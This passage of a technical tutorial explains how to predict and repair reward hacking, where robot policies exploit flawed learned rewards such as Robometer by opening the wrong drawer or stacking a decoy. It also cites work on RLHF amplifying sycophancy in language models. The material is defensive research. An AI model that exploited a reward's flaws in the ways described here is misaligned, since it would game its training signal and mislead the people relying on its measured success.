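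The explanation starts from an idealized form of training that maximizes reward while penalizing distance from the initial policy. Let τ be one execution of the task from start to finish, r(τ) its reward, and π₀(τ) and π(τ) its probabilities under the initial and new policies. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(τ) log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) measures how far the new policy has moved. It is zero if the policies are identical and positive otherwise. Training maximizes

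Σ π(τ)r(τ) − β KL(π‖π₀),

where a smaller β allows the policy to move further. To find the best policy, define

π_β(τ) = π₀(τ) e^(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for r(τ) and substituting it into the objective gives

β log Z − β KL(π‖π_β).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is highest when π = π_β. The best policy therefore keeps the initial policy's executions but multiplies each one's probability by an exponential of its reward.

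For an outcome c, such as a wrong-object failure, let p₀(c) be its initial probability. Let M_c be the average of e^(r/β) over the initial executions with that outcome, and M the average over all of them. The new probability is

p_β(c) = p₀(c) M_c / M.

If β is large, so that training changes the policy only slightly, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. With r̄_c for the outcome's mean reward and r̄ for the mean over all executions, this gives

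p_β(c) ≈ p₀(c) [1 + (r̄_c − r̄)/β].

An outcome becomes more common if its mean reward is above the overall mean, even if another outcome scores higher. On the drawer task, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for other failures. As a rough illustration, suppose every execution scores exactly the mean for its outcome and β = 1. Reweighting then raises successes from 17% to 23% of executions and wrong-object failures from 14% to 18%, while other failures fall from 69% to 58%.

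The observed changes fit this pattern. In a related study with a different drawer layout, the researchers compared each test run before and after training, across five training runs. Among the failures that were not initially wrong-object failures, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false belief. For roughly 30% to 40% of their test questions, a reward model gave agreeing answers a higher mean score than correct ones. They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on the questions where agreement scored higher, and rarer on the others. *CriticHack* extends this work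 by using the condition to predict the results of reinforcement learning, in most cases before training.

Comparing means can fail when training changes the policy a lot, because a few very high scores can then reverse the result, as Shapira and colleagues point out. Suppose 99% of slow contacts score 0 and 1% score 10, while everything else scores 1. Slow contacts have a mean of 0.1, so slight training makes them rarer. But with β = 1, the average of e^r is about 221 for slow contacts and 2.7 for everything else, so slow contacts become far more common. The tester should therefore look at the highest scores as well as the means.

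*CriticHack* also reports experiments in which success fell. Training left the robot's main network fixed and changed only how often the robot used each of 24 fixed sequences of random noise to generate its actions. In one run on the drawer task, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 while successes fell from 12 to 4, so an ordinary check of the success rate would have caught the problem.

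### Checking a reward before training

Because the condition depends only on what the initial policy does, *CriticHack* turns it into a check with four steps:

1. Run the initial policy on the test scenes.
2. Sort the executions into successes, wrong-object failures and all other failures.
3. Use the proposed reward to score each one.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the executions they compete with.

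Choosing the competing executions requires some knowledge of the policy. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other execution, so the comparison is with the overall mean. In a second task, the policy had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a decoy cube. The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position, and training could change which position it preferred, so stacking the decoy competed with stacking the target.

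Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from one of the two positions, whichever cube stood there. The researchers therefore predicted that training with a decoy of nearly the same red as the correct cube would increase wrong-object stacks only if the decoy stood in the higher-scoring position. They also predicted no increase when training mixed this decoy with a blue one, because Robometer gave stacks of the blue cube low scores and the policy had to choose the same position for both decoys.

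The check predicted the direction correctly in all nine studies:

| Task and reward | Mean score of wrong-object failures | Mean score of competing executions | Predicted to increase? | Wrong-object failures before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | yes | 14% → 25% |
| drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | yes | 14% → 26% |
| drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | yes | 14% → 25% |
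| drawer with another layout and initial policy, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | yes | 17% → 20% |
| drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | no | 14% → 16% |
| stacking, decoy in preferred position, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | yes | 20% → 69% |
| stacking, target in preferred position, Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | no | 18% → 0% |
| stacking, two decoy colors, Robometer | 0.45 | 0.67 | no | 18% → 0% |
| stacking, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | no | 20% → 0% |

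The rise from 14% to 16% counts as no increase because training on the simulator's measure of completion gave the same result. The researchers made seven of the nine predictions before training, all except those for the two drawer studies that used Robometer's ordinary success score.

Nine correct predictions are good evidence, but the studies are not independent, because they cover only two tasks and eight of them use some version of Robometer. The method was better at predicting increases than decreases. For three control rewards on the drawer task, reweighting predicted that wrong-object failures would fall by 2.5 to 5.8 points. The measured changes ranged from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 1.9 points.

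In the experiments with fixed noise sequences, the gap between the wrong-object mean and the overall mean was a better predictor of the change in wrong-object failures than the AUROC. On the drawer task with Robometer, the correlation with the measured change was 0.80 for the gap and 0.10 for the AUROC. These figures are imprecise because they come from only five training runs. Across 26 settings on both tasks, full reweighting predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes.

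Stopping training early did not avoid the problem. In the study with another drawer layout, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds of training, 2.0 after 20, 2.7 after 30 and 3.8 after 40. A retest at the first checkpoint would have had only a small change in behavior to detect, while the check needed no training.

### Putting the other objects back

The re-rendered reward in the table is a repair that uses a state intervention. After each execution, the researchers took the simulator state behind each of the eight images that Robometer scores and returned every object that the instruction did not name to its initial position. They left the robot and the named objects alone, rendered the images again and gave them to Robometer. For example, if the robot had opened the upper drawer and the instruction did not name it, the new images showed that drawer in its initial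 position.

On the initial policy's drawer runs, this lowered the mean score from 0.61 to 0.19 for wrong-object failures, but only from 0.64 to 0.61 for successes. So most of the score for opening the wrong drawer came from that drawer's movement. Training on the new reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, about the same as training on the simulator's measure of completion. On the stacking task, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong-object stacks disappeared.

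Rendering the images again could have changed the scores by itself, so the researchers trained other policies on images they had re-rendered without moving any objects back, as a sham edit. On the stacking task, wrong-object stacks rose from 26 of 128 to between 47 and 91, depending on the training run. On the drawer task, wrong-object failures rose from 72 of 512 to 133. The improvement therefore came from moving the objects back.

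A simpler repair, giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, did not work. The initial policy had moved another drawer by more than that in 85 of its 88 successful drawer runs. Training on this rule reduced the number of successes from 88 to 25.

Re-rendering also has the drawback of removing the effects of moving an unnamed object, including effects a designer might care about. A robot that knocked over a vase on its way to the drawer would lose no reward, because the vase would be upright again in the images. That is acceptable for a component labeled "middle drawer open", but a component labeled "damage" would need images that show the fallen vase.

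The researchers then tested the policies on a physical robot arm, a Franka Research 3, with a cabinet matching the simulated one. They did no further training on the robot. Each row of the table covers 120 trials, and each trained row combines three policies:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| initial | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| trained on the simulator's measure of completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
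| trained on re-rendered Robometer | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The wrong-object failure rate was 14.2 points higher for Robometer's policies than for those trained on completion, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. The interval is wide, but all three Robometer policies had more of these failures than any other policy. The comparison with re-rendering is slightly weaker because the researchers ran those trials later instead of mixing them with the others.

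The check also worked on video from the real robot. Robometer gave the initial policy's wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all of that policy's trials.

### Applying the check to a labeled component

When the reward is a sum of components, the tester adds up each component within each execution, then compares the total reward for a suspicious outcome with the total for the executions it competes with. The difference in total reward is the sum of the differences in the components, so the tester can see which components account for it. Repeating the comparison with the reference functions shows whether the difference is legitimate.

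Suppose the initial policy passes the obstacle with a fast contact in 60% of executions and a slow one in 5%, and takes the detour in 35%. The detour costs 4 points of energy, and power is otherwise the same in all three cases. The mean score for slow contacts, minus the mean over all executions, is:

| Component | Learned components | Reference functions |
|---|---|---|
| collision | +5.05 | −3.50 |
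| energy | +0.70 | +1.40 |
| total | +5.75 | −2.10 |

Slow contacts score above average under the learned components, so the check predicts that training will make them more common, whereas they should become rarer under the reference functions. Most of the discrepancy comes from the collision component, which favors slow contacts when it should discourage them. The energy component's difference has the right sign but is too small.

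This comparison shows which states to examine, but not what the collision component responds to. Slow contacts may also happen in darker aisles or with smaller boxes, so the tester still has to save states from these contacts and edit contact and speed in them. The comparison can also miss an unfaithful component if another component cancels its error in the total, so the tester still needs to run the ordinary tests of each label on a reward that passes.

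### Behavior that the policy has not invented yet

Reweighting cannot produce an execution that the initial policy never would. For example, if the initial policy never makes slow contact, the reweighted policy won't either, whereas real training can produce new behavior. *CriticHack* acknowledges this limit.

Even behavior the policy already produces can be too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose one execution in 1,000 involves a slow contact and scores 5 points more than the others. With β = 1, reweighting raises the share of slow contacts from 0.1% to about 13%. But a tester who runs the initial policy 512 times has a 60% chance of seeing none. A targeted search for high-scoring behavior could help, and so could making the edits at speeds the initial policy doesn't use.

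The formula also lets the policy change its behavior in each situation separately, but a real policy usually uses one network for all situations. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this difference with a small network that answered 64 multiplication problems. A flawed checker gave full reward for the right answer and for one wrong answer to each problem. Because both answers earned the same reward, reweighting should have left their relative frequency unchanged. At first, 12.8% of the accepted answers were wrong.

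Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When all the problems accepted the same one, the share ended at 16.0% on average, with large differences between runs. With training steps three times as large, the share rose by 60 percentage points. The number of problems sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference when each problem had its own parameters. Li and colleagues explain that a shared network carries what it learns on one problem over to the others. A robot that learns to push slowly past one obstacle could similarly start doing so at others, though the experiment is far from robotics.

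For both reasons, a good result before training does not replace tests at later checkpoints. Retraining the reward does not remove the need for these tests either. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeatedly collected new preferences on a language model's latest answers, retrained the reward model and trained the language model again. The preferences came from a much larger reward model instead of human judges. The language model exploited the reward less with each round, but had not fully stopped after four. A tester should save new base states after each round and keep the old ones to check whether a repair has damaged a response that used to be correct.

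All these tests need information that the reward model doesn't provide. Editing states requires a simulator. The check before training needs only outcome labels, which a person can supply for a physical robot by watching videos. That is practical for the 120 trials of the initial policy, but much less so for the 5,040 executions in each training run in *CriticHack*.

The labels also have to distinguish the outcome that matters. If the researchers had recorded only success or failure on the drawer task, the mean score for failures would have been about 0.25, below the overall mean of 0.32. The check would then have correctly predicted that failures would become rarer, but it would have missed the increase in wrong-object failures.

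## What to do when a component fails

When a component responds wrongly to an edit, the fault may lie in the component, the edit or the specification. The edit may have changed something it shouldn't have, or the specification may require the wrong response. Retraining the component would fix neither of these problems and could spoil a good component, so the tester should find the cause first.

### Finding the cause

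The response table narrows down the possible causes, and one more edit can often decide between them:

| Pattern in the response table | Likely cause | Next edit |
|---|---|---|
| sham edits change the output about as much as real ones, or unrelated components all respond | faulty edit | make the same change another way, such as moving the robot instead of the shelf |
| the response is regular but differs from the reference function | wrong specification | one for which two meanings of the label predict different outputs |
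| the component responds to something that usually accompanies its factor | spurious cue | show the cue without the factor, then the factor without the cue |
| the component does not respond to its own factor at all | missing input | change the factor and compare the network's inputs before and after |
| the gain is right within the range of the training data and wrong outside it | a factor or combination that never varied in training | move one variable from inside the range to outside in small steps |

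The warehouse robot's collision component has a gain of 1.0 at a speed of 1 but only 0.1 at a speed of 0.1. The gain starts to fall just below a speed of 1, where the training data has no contacts, so the likely cause is the lack of slow contacts in training. Another possible explanation is that the component measures impact and the specification is wrong to require contact. But a penalty for impact should grow when the speed is raised from 1 to 2 during contact, and the output stays at −10.

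The energy component responds to contact even when power is fixed. Changing power at fixed contact also moves the output by 0.5 points per unit, as it should. The network therefore has access to power and does not need to estimate it from contact, so contact is a spurious cue.

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) gives an example of a missing input. A robot arm had to keep an open cup away from a laptop but could carry a closed cup anywhere. One of the paper's networks received the positions of objects but not whether the cup was open, so it learned the same response for both cups. A network that receives identical inputs for two states must produce identical outputs, so more training data cannot help.

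### When to change the label

Sometimes the component is fine and only its name is wrong. If a "progress" component turns out to measure speed, and the designer wants to reward speed, renaming it "speed" makes every explanation that uses it accurate, without any retraining.

However, renaming a component does not change what a policy learns. The designer could accurately rename the robot's collision component "contact, scaled by speed up to 1", but the robot would still push slowly past shelves. Renaming is right only if the designer is content with what the component rewards. It also leaves the reward without a component for the factor that the old label named, so the designer has to decide whether to add one for it.

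A new label needs its own reference function and test. The component needs repair if no short description fits its responses, or if the description holds in the training data but not in the states the policy reaches.

### Restricting what a component can see

A network cannot respond directly to something it does not receive. If the energy component receives only power, it cannot penalize contact separately. Giving the collision component only contact would also fix it, since its input would then be the same for slow and fast contacts.

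Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, found that networks learned features better without irrelevant inputs, even when those inputs were accurate. They trained each network to compute one feature of a robot arm's situation, such as its closeness to a laptop. The full input had 36 numbers, 27 for positions and 9 for the orientation of the robot's hand. For all six features, networks that received only the positions or only the orientation, whichever the feature needed, had lower errors than networks that received all 36 numbers. One feature penalized collisions with two objects and, more mildly, passing between them. The network learned only the rough shape of this feature from all 27 position inputs, but it also learned the finer structure from just the 9 that mattered.

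The researchers also tried to choose the inputs automatically. They trained one network on positions and another on orientation, using half of the data, and kept whichever did better on the other half. This picked the right inputs about 85% of the time, and the results were worse when it didn't. Both halves came from the same source, so the method could not have rejected an input that was misleading throughout the data.

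A gentler restriction leaves every input in place and penalizes the network for responding to the wrong ones. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, used this to learn rewards for a robot arm carrying a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. A language model read each instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop", and marked which of 19 inputs were relevant. Training then added this penalty for each state s:

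λ Σ_j (1 − m_j) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|.

Here m_j is 1 if input j is relevant and 0 if not, s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same state with random noise added to input j, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty in effect turns a test of off-target responses into a training objective.

When the marks were correct, both the penalty and setting irrelevant inputs to zero worked better than training on the instructions alone. When the marks came from the language model, the penalty still worked, but setting inputs to zero did badly, probably because it removed some useful inputs. On a physical robot, paths chosen with the learned reward lost 45% less true reward on average when training included the penalty than when it used the instructions alone.

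Someone testing labels already has a list of the factors that should not matter, so they don't need a language model to guess it. Camera images are the main difficulty because contact, speed and color all come from the same pixels, but the tester can still apply the penalty by editing the simulator state and rendering both versions. As with the feeding robot of Tien and colleagues, neither method ensures that a component responds correctly to its own factor.

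### Teaching one feature at a time

Bobu and colleagues mainly proposed having people teach a robot each feature separately. To teach closeness to a laptop, a person places the robot's hand above the laptop and guides it away until the distance seems sufficient. This path is called a feature trace, and the feature's value should fall all along it. Every earlier state should score higher than every later one, so a trace of 39 states, the average length in one experiment, provides 741 ordered pairs. The network learns from these pairs with the same preference model that Tien and colleagues used, applied to single states instead of trajectories. To put the traces on a common scale, training also treats all their starting points as equal to each other, and does the same for their end points.

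The robot requests traces when a person corrects it in a way that its existing features cannot explain. To detect this, it estimates β in a model where people choose a corrected path τ with probability proportional to e^(βR(τ)), and R is the current reward. A low β means that the correction looks almost random under the current reward, so a feature is probably missing. This check is a useful addition to tests of existing labels, which cannot reveal a missing component.

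In three tasks with one unknown feature each, rewards built this way were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from whole demonstrations, regardless of the amount of data. Twelve people then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each feature. The quality of their features was much closer to that of experts' features than to that of untrained networks, although all twelve people had technical backgrounds. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to rewards in which people teach every feature from scratch. The extended method usually beat learning from demonstrations, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features.

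Traces require human effort, and some labels are hard to teach with them. Bobu and colleagues expect trouble with abstract features, such as comfort, and with features that change abruptly, which would include contact. A simulator can supply exact training targets for contact and power without human help, so traces are more useful for labels that depend on human judgment, such as being too close to a person.

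Teaching a feature separately does not remove spurious cues from the traces. If a cup stands beside the laptop, guiding the arm away from one also guides it away from the other. To separate the two, Ngui and colleagues kept the robot's motion fixed and moved the laptop. None of their networks learned from ordinary traces that only the laptop mattered. When trained on traces that moved the laptop, a network that received each object's type and position relative to the robot's hand learned nearly the right feature. Two other new designs responded over too wide an area, and Bobu and colleagues' original design still failed, so the edits helped only when the network also had suitable inputs. Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and have not yet tested whether other people would find such edits natural.

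### Asking for reasons

People can also say why they prefer one trajectory to another. Hwang and colleagues evaluated this idea by pairing each preference with a reason, such as "the cube is larger". Their evaluation included the color-swap test, in which reward networks confused a cube's size with its color.

A fixed language model turns the reason into a list of numbers, ψ, and the task description into another, θ. A trainable network turns each trajectory into a third list, φ, and the reward is φ·θ. The method splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

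φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ, φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

The reward then has two parts, φ∥·θ and φ⊥·θ. Training makes the first part account for the preference. A strict version also pushes the second part to be equal for both trajectories, while a looser version only pushes it to differ less between them than the first part does. If color ends up in the second part, it can no longer explain why someone preferred the larger cube.

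The researchers also used Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They trained on three tasks and tested on a fourth, picking up and placing an object without a wall in the way. In a separate experiment, the preferred examples of pushing had a blue background and the others a gray one. The colors were the other way round for pushing past a wall, and the test swapped the backgrounds in both tasks. The table shows how often each reward ranked pairs correctly:

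| Test | One task, no reasons | Several tasks, no reasons | Reasons, strict | Reasons, looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pulling the larger cube, colors swapped, camera images | 5.3% | 58.7% | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| Meta-World, new task | – | 54.7% | 66.3% | 62.7% |
| Meta-World, pushing, backgrounds swapped | 23.3% | 36.7% | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| Meta-World, pushing past a wall, backgrounds swapped | 11.3% | 22.7% | 76.0% | 90.0% |

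Part of the improvement came from training on several tasks, because the cue pointed in opposite directions in different tasks, and the rest came from the reasons. The gain on the new task was modest, given that guessing would score 50%. But when the networks received state variables instead of images, the reasons lowered accuracy on pulling from 90.7% to 86.0% under the strict version.

Meta-World's own rewards are sums of named components, such as grasping and lifting. A program chose the reason for each preference at random, favoring the components on which the preferred trajectory had the largest advantage. This makes the experiment unusually close to one with labeled reward components, although the learned reward still had a single output.

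Not every preference needs a reason. In a color-swap test on picking up cubes, accuracy was 82.0% when every pair came with a reason and 78.3% when only a quarter did. A network trained on that task alone, without reasons, reached 54.0%. But the program's reasons were always relevant, and people's may be vague or mistaken. All the experiments were in simulation.

### Training on edited examples

The tester can also use the edits that revealed a fault as training data. For the warehouse robot, the tester could add examples of slow contacts with a collision target of −10, and examples of contacts at low power with an energy target that depends only on power. The simulator and the reference functions provide these targets automatically.

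The best evidence that this works comes from reward models that score text. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, used a language model to make answers better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and trained the reward model to rank the two versions correctly. Their method, Crome, also needs examples in which the score should not change. It gets them by attaching two answers to an unrelated question, so that neither is relevant, and labeling the pair a tie. If Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), the training loss for a tie is

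−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is lowest when Δ is zero.

With one base model, Crome reached 87.8% accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for an earlier method that also added training examples. It beat the earlier method on 21 of 23 kinds of rewriting that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing, though it had not trained on them. Leaving out the ties made it less robust. Crome also had small losses, such as scoring 3.3 points lower than the earlier method on difficult chat questions in another version of the same model.

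*DynaCF* gives an original example less weight in training when the current reward model is more sensitive to surface features on that example. If the sensitivity is s, the weight is max(0.1, 1 − s). On the hardest part of another benchmark, RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a smaller model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for a larger one. The training overhead was 12% to 13%.

The weights need to be recalculated as the model changes during training. Weights calculated once before training lowered the smaller model's overall accuracy from 69.0% to 66.4%. Adding the edited answers as extra training examples also lowered the average over three benchmarks, from 74.9% to 74.4% or 73.8%, depending on how much the examples counted. This does not contradict Crome's results, because the extra examples only taught the model to score an edited answer above the rejected one, not to give the original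 and edited answers equal scores.

Reweighting cannot repair the robot's collision component because the training data contains no slow contacts to weight more heavily. It could help with the energy component if the data includes at least a few contacts at low power.

### Examples that no policy would produce

One response is to collect the states in which a policy exploits a component and add them to the training data with low scores. A small experiment, posted as a forum comment with code, suggests that this can correct the policy's behavior without correcting the component's label.

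The experiment used a toy video game in which the player rescues people and a score bar grows with each rescue. A reward network trained to recognize rescues had mostly learned to recognize the bar, and a policy exploited this by triggering a picture the same color as the bar. Adding that policy's high-scoring frames as negative examples led to a policy that rescued people.

The commenter then tested the bar and the rescue separately. The network's response to a growing bar without a rescue was 0.578 before the negative examples and 0.597 after. Its response to a rescue with a frozen bar stayed near zero, and using up to 720 negative examples made no real difference.

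Edited positive examples had a much larger effect. The commenter re-rendered rescues with the bar frozen and labeled them as successes. As few as 40 of these frames raised the response to rescues without bar movement. The response to the bar alone fell from 0.516 to 0.191, although no bar-only frame had been labeled negative. These measurements came from levels the network had not trained on.

The proposed explanation is that the negative examples came from actual play, where every rescue moves the bar. The network can learn from them that a particular exploit is worth nothing, but they never include a rescue in which the bar stays still, which only an edit can produce. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is one informal experiment on one simple game, with no margins of error.

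The same could happen to a robot's "delivered" component that responds to a green light at the loading dock. Negative examples of green crates might stop the robot from parking in front of them. But if the light comes on with every delivery, the tester has to create deliveries without the light and also turn the light on when nothing has been delivered.

### Keeping some edits for testing

Once an edit has been used for training, passing a test with that edit no longer shows that the label is faithful. The network may have learned to handle only that kind of edit. It may even recognize edited images by traces of the editing, which is a reason to include sham edits with unchanged targets in the training data.

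Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, showed how narrow the benefit can be. They trained language networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks learned from ordinary examples and others from pairs in which a small edit changed the correct answer. Every training set had 1,400 examples. Accuracy on different kinds of edits was:

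| Training examples | Inserted words | Replaced words | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| inserted words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| replaced phrases | 76.4% | 77.1% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions improved results on insertions but worsened them on the other two kinds of edit. A tester who checked only insertions would have called the repair a success. Training on phrase replacements, a broader kind of edit, generalized better.

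Joshi and He explain the damage with a simple linear model. When an edit changes the correct answer, the features it leaves unchanged appear not to matter, even if they do. They prove that editing only some of the relevant features can produce a larger error than not editing at all. In their example, this happens if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the relevant features' total signal, measured in squared units. If all the robot's training edits involve shelves, the collision component could similarly learn to ignore boxes.

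The tester should therefore divide the edits before starting any repair:

| What to hold out | Use for training | Keep for testing |
|---|---|---|
| types of edit | moving a shelf against the robot | inserting an object, or driving the robot into one |
| objects | shelves and boxes | barrels and carts |
| base states | most of the simulator runs | other whole runs, and states reached by a policy trained on the repaired reward |

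Crome's 23 kinds of rewriting are a good example of held-out edits. By contrast, one test in *Masked IRL* used nearly the same edit as the training penalty. It added random noise to irrelevant inputs and measured how much the reward varied. The low variation is therefore weaker evidence than the better choice of paths.

The tester should rerun the whole response table after a repair, since repairing one component can change others that share its network. Held-out edits lose their value if the tester looks at the results and then adjusts the component again. A simulator can supply new base states indefinitely, but the types of edit and object are limited, so it makes sense to save a few for testing the final version.
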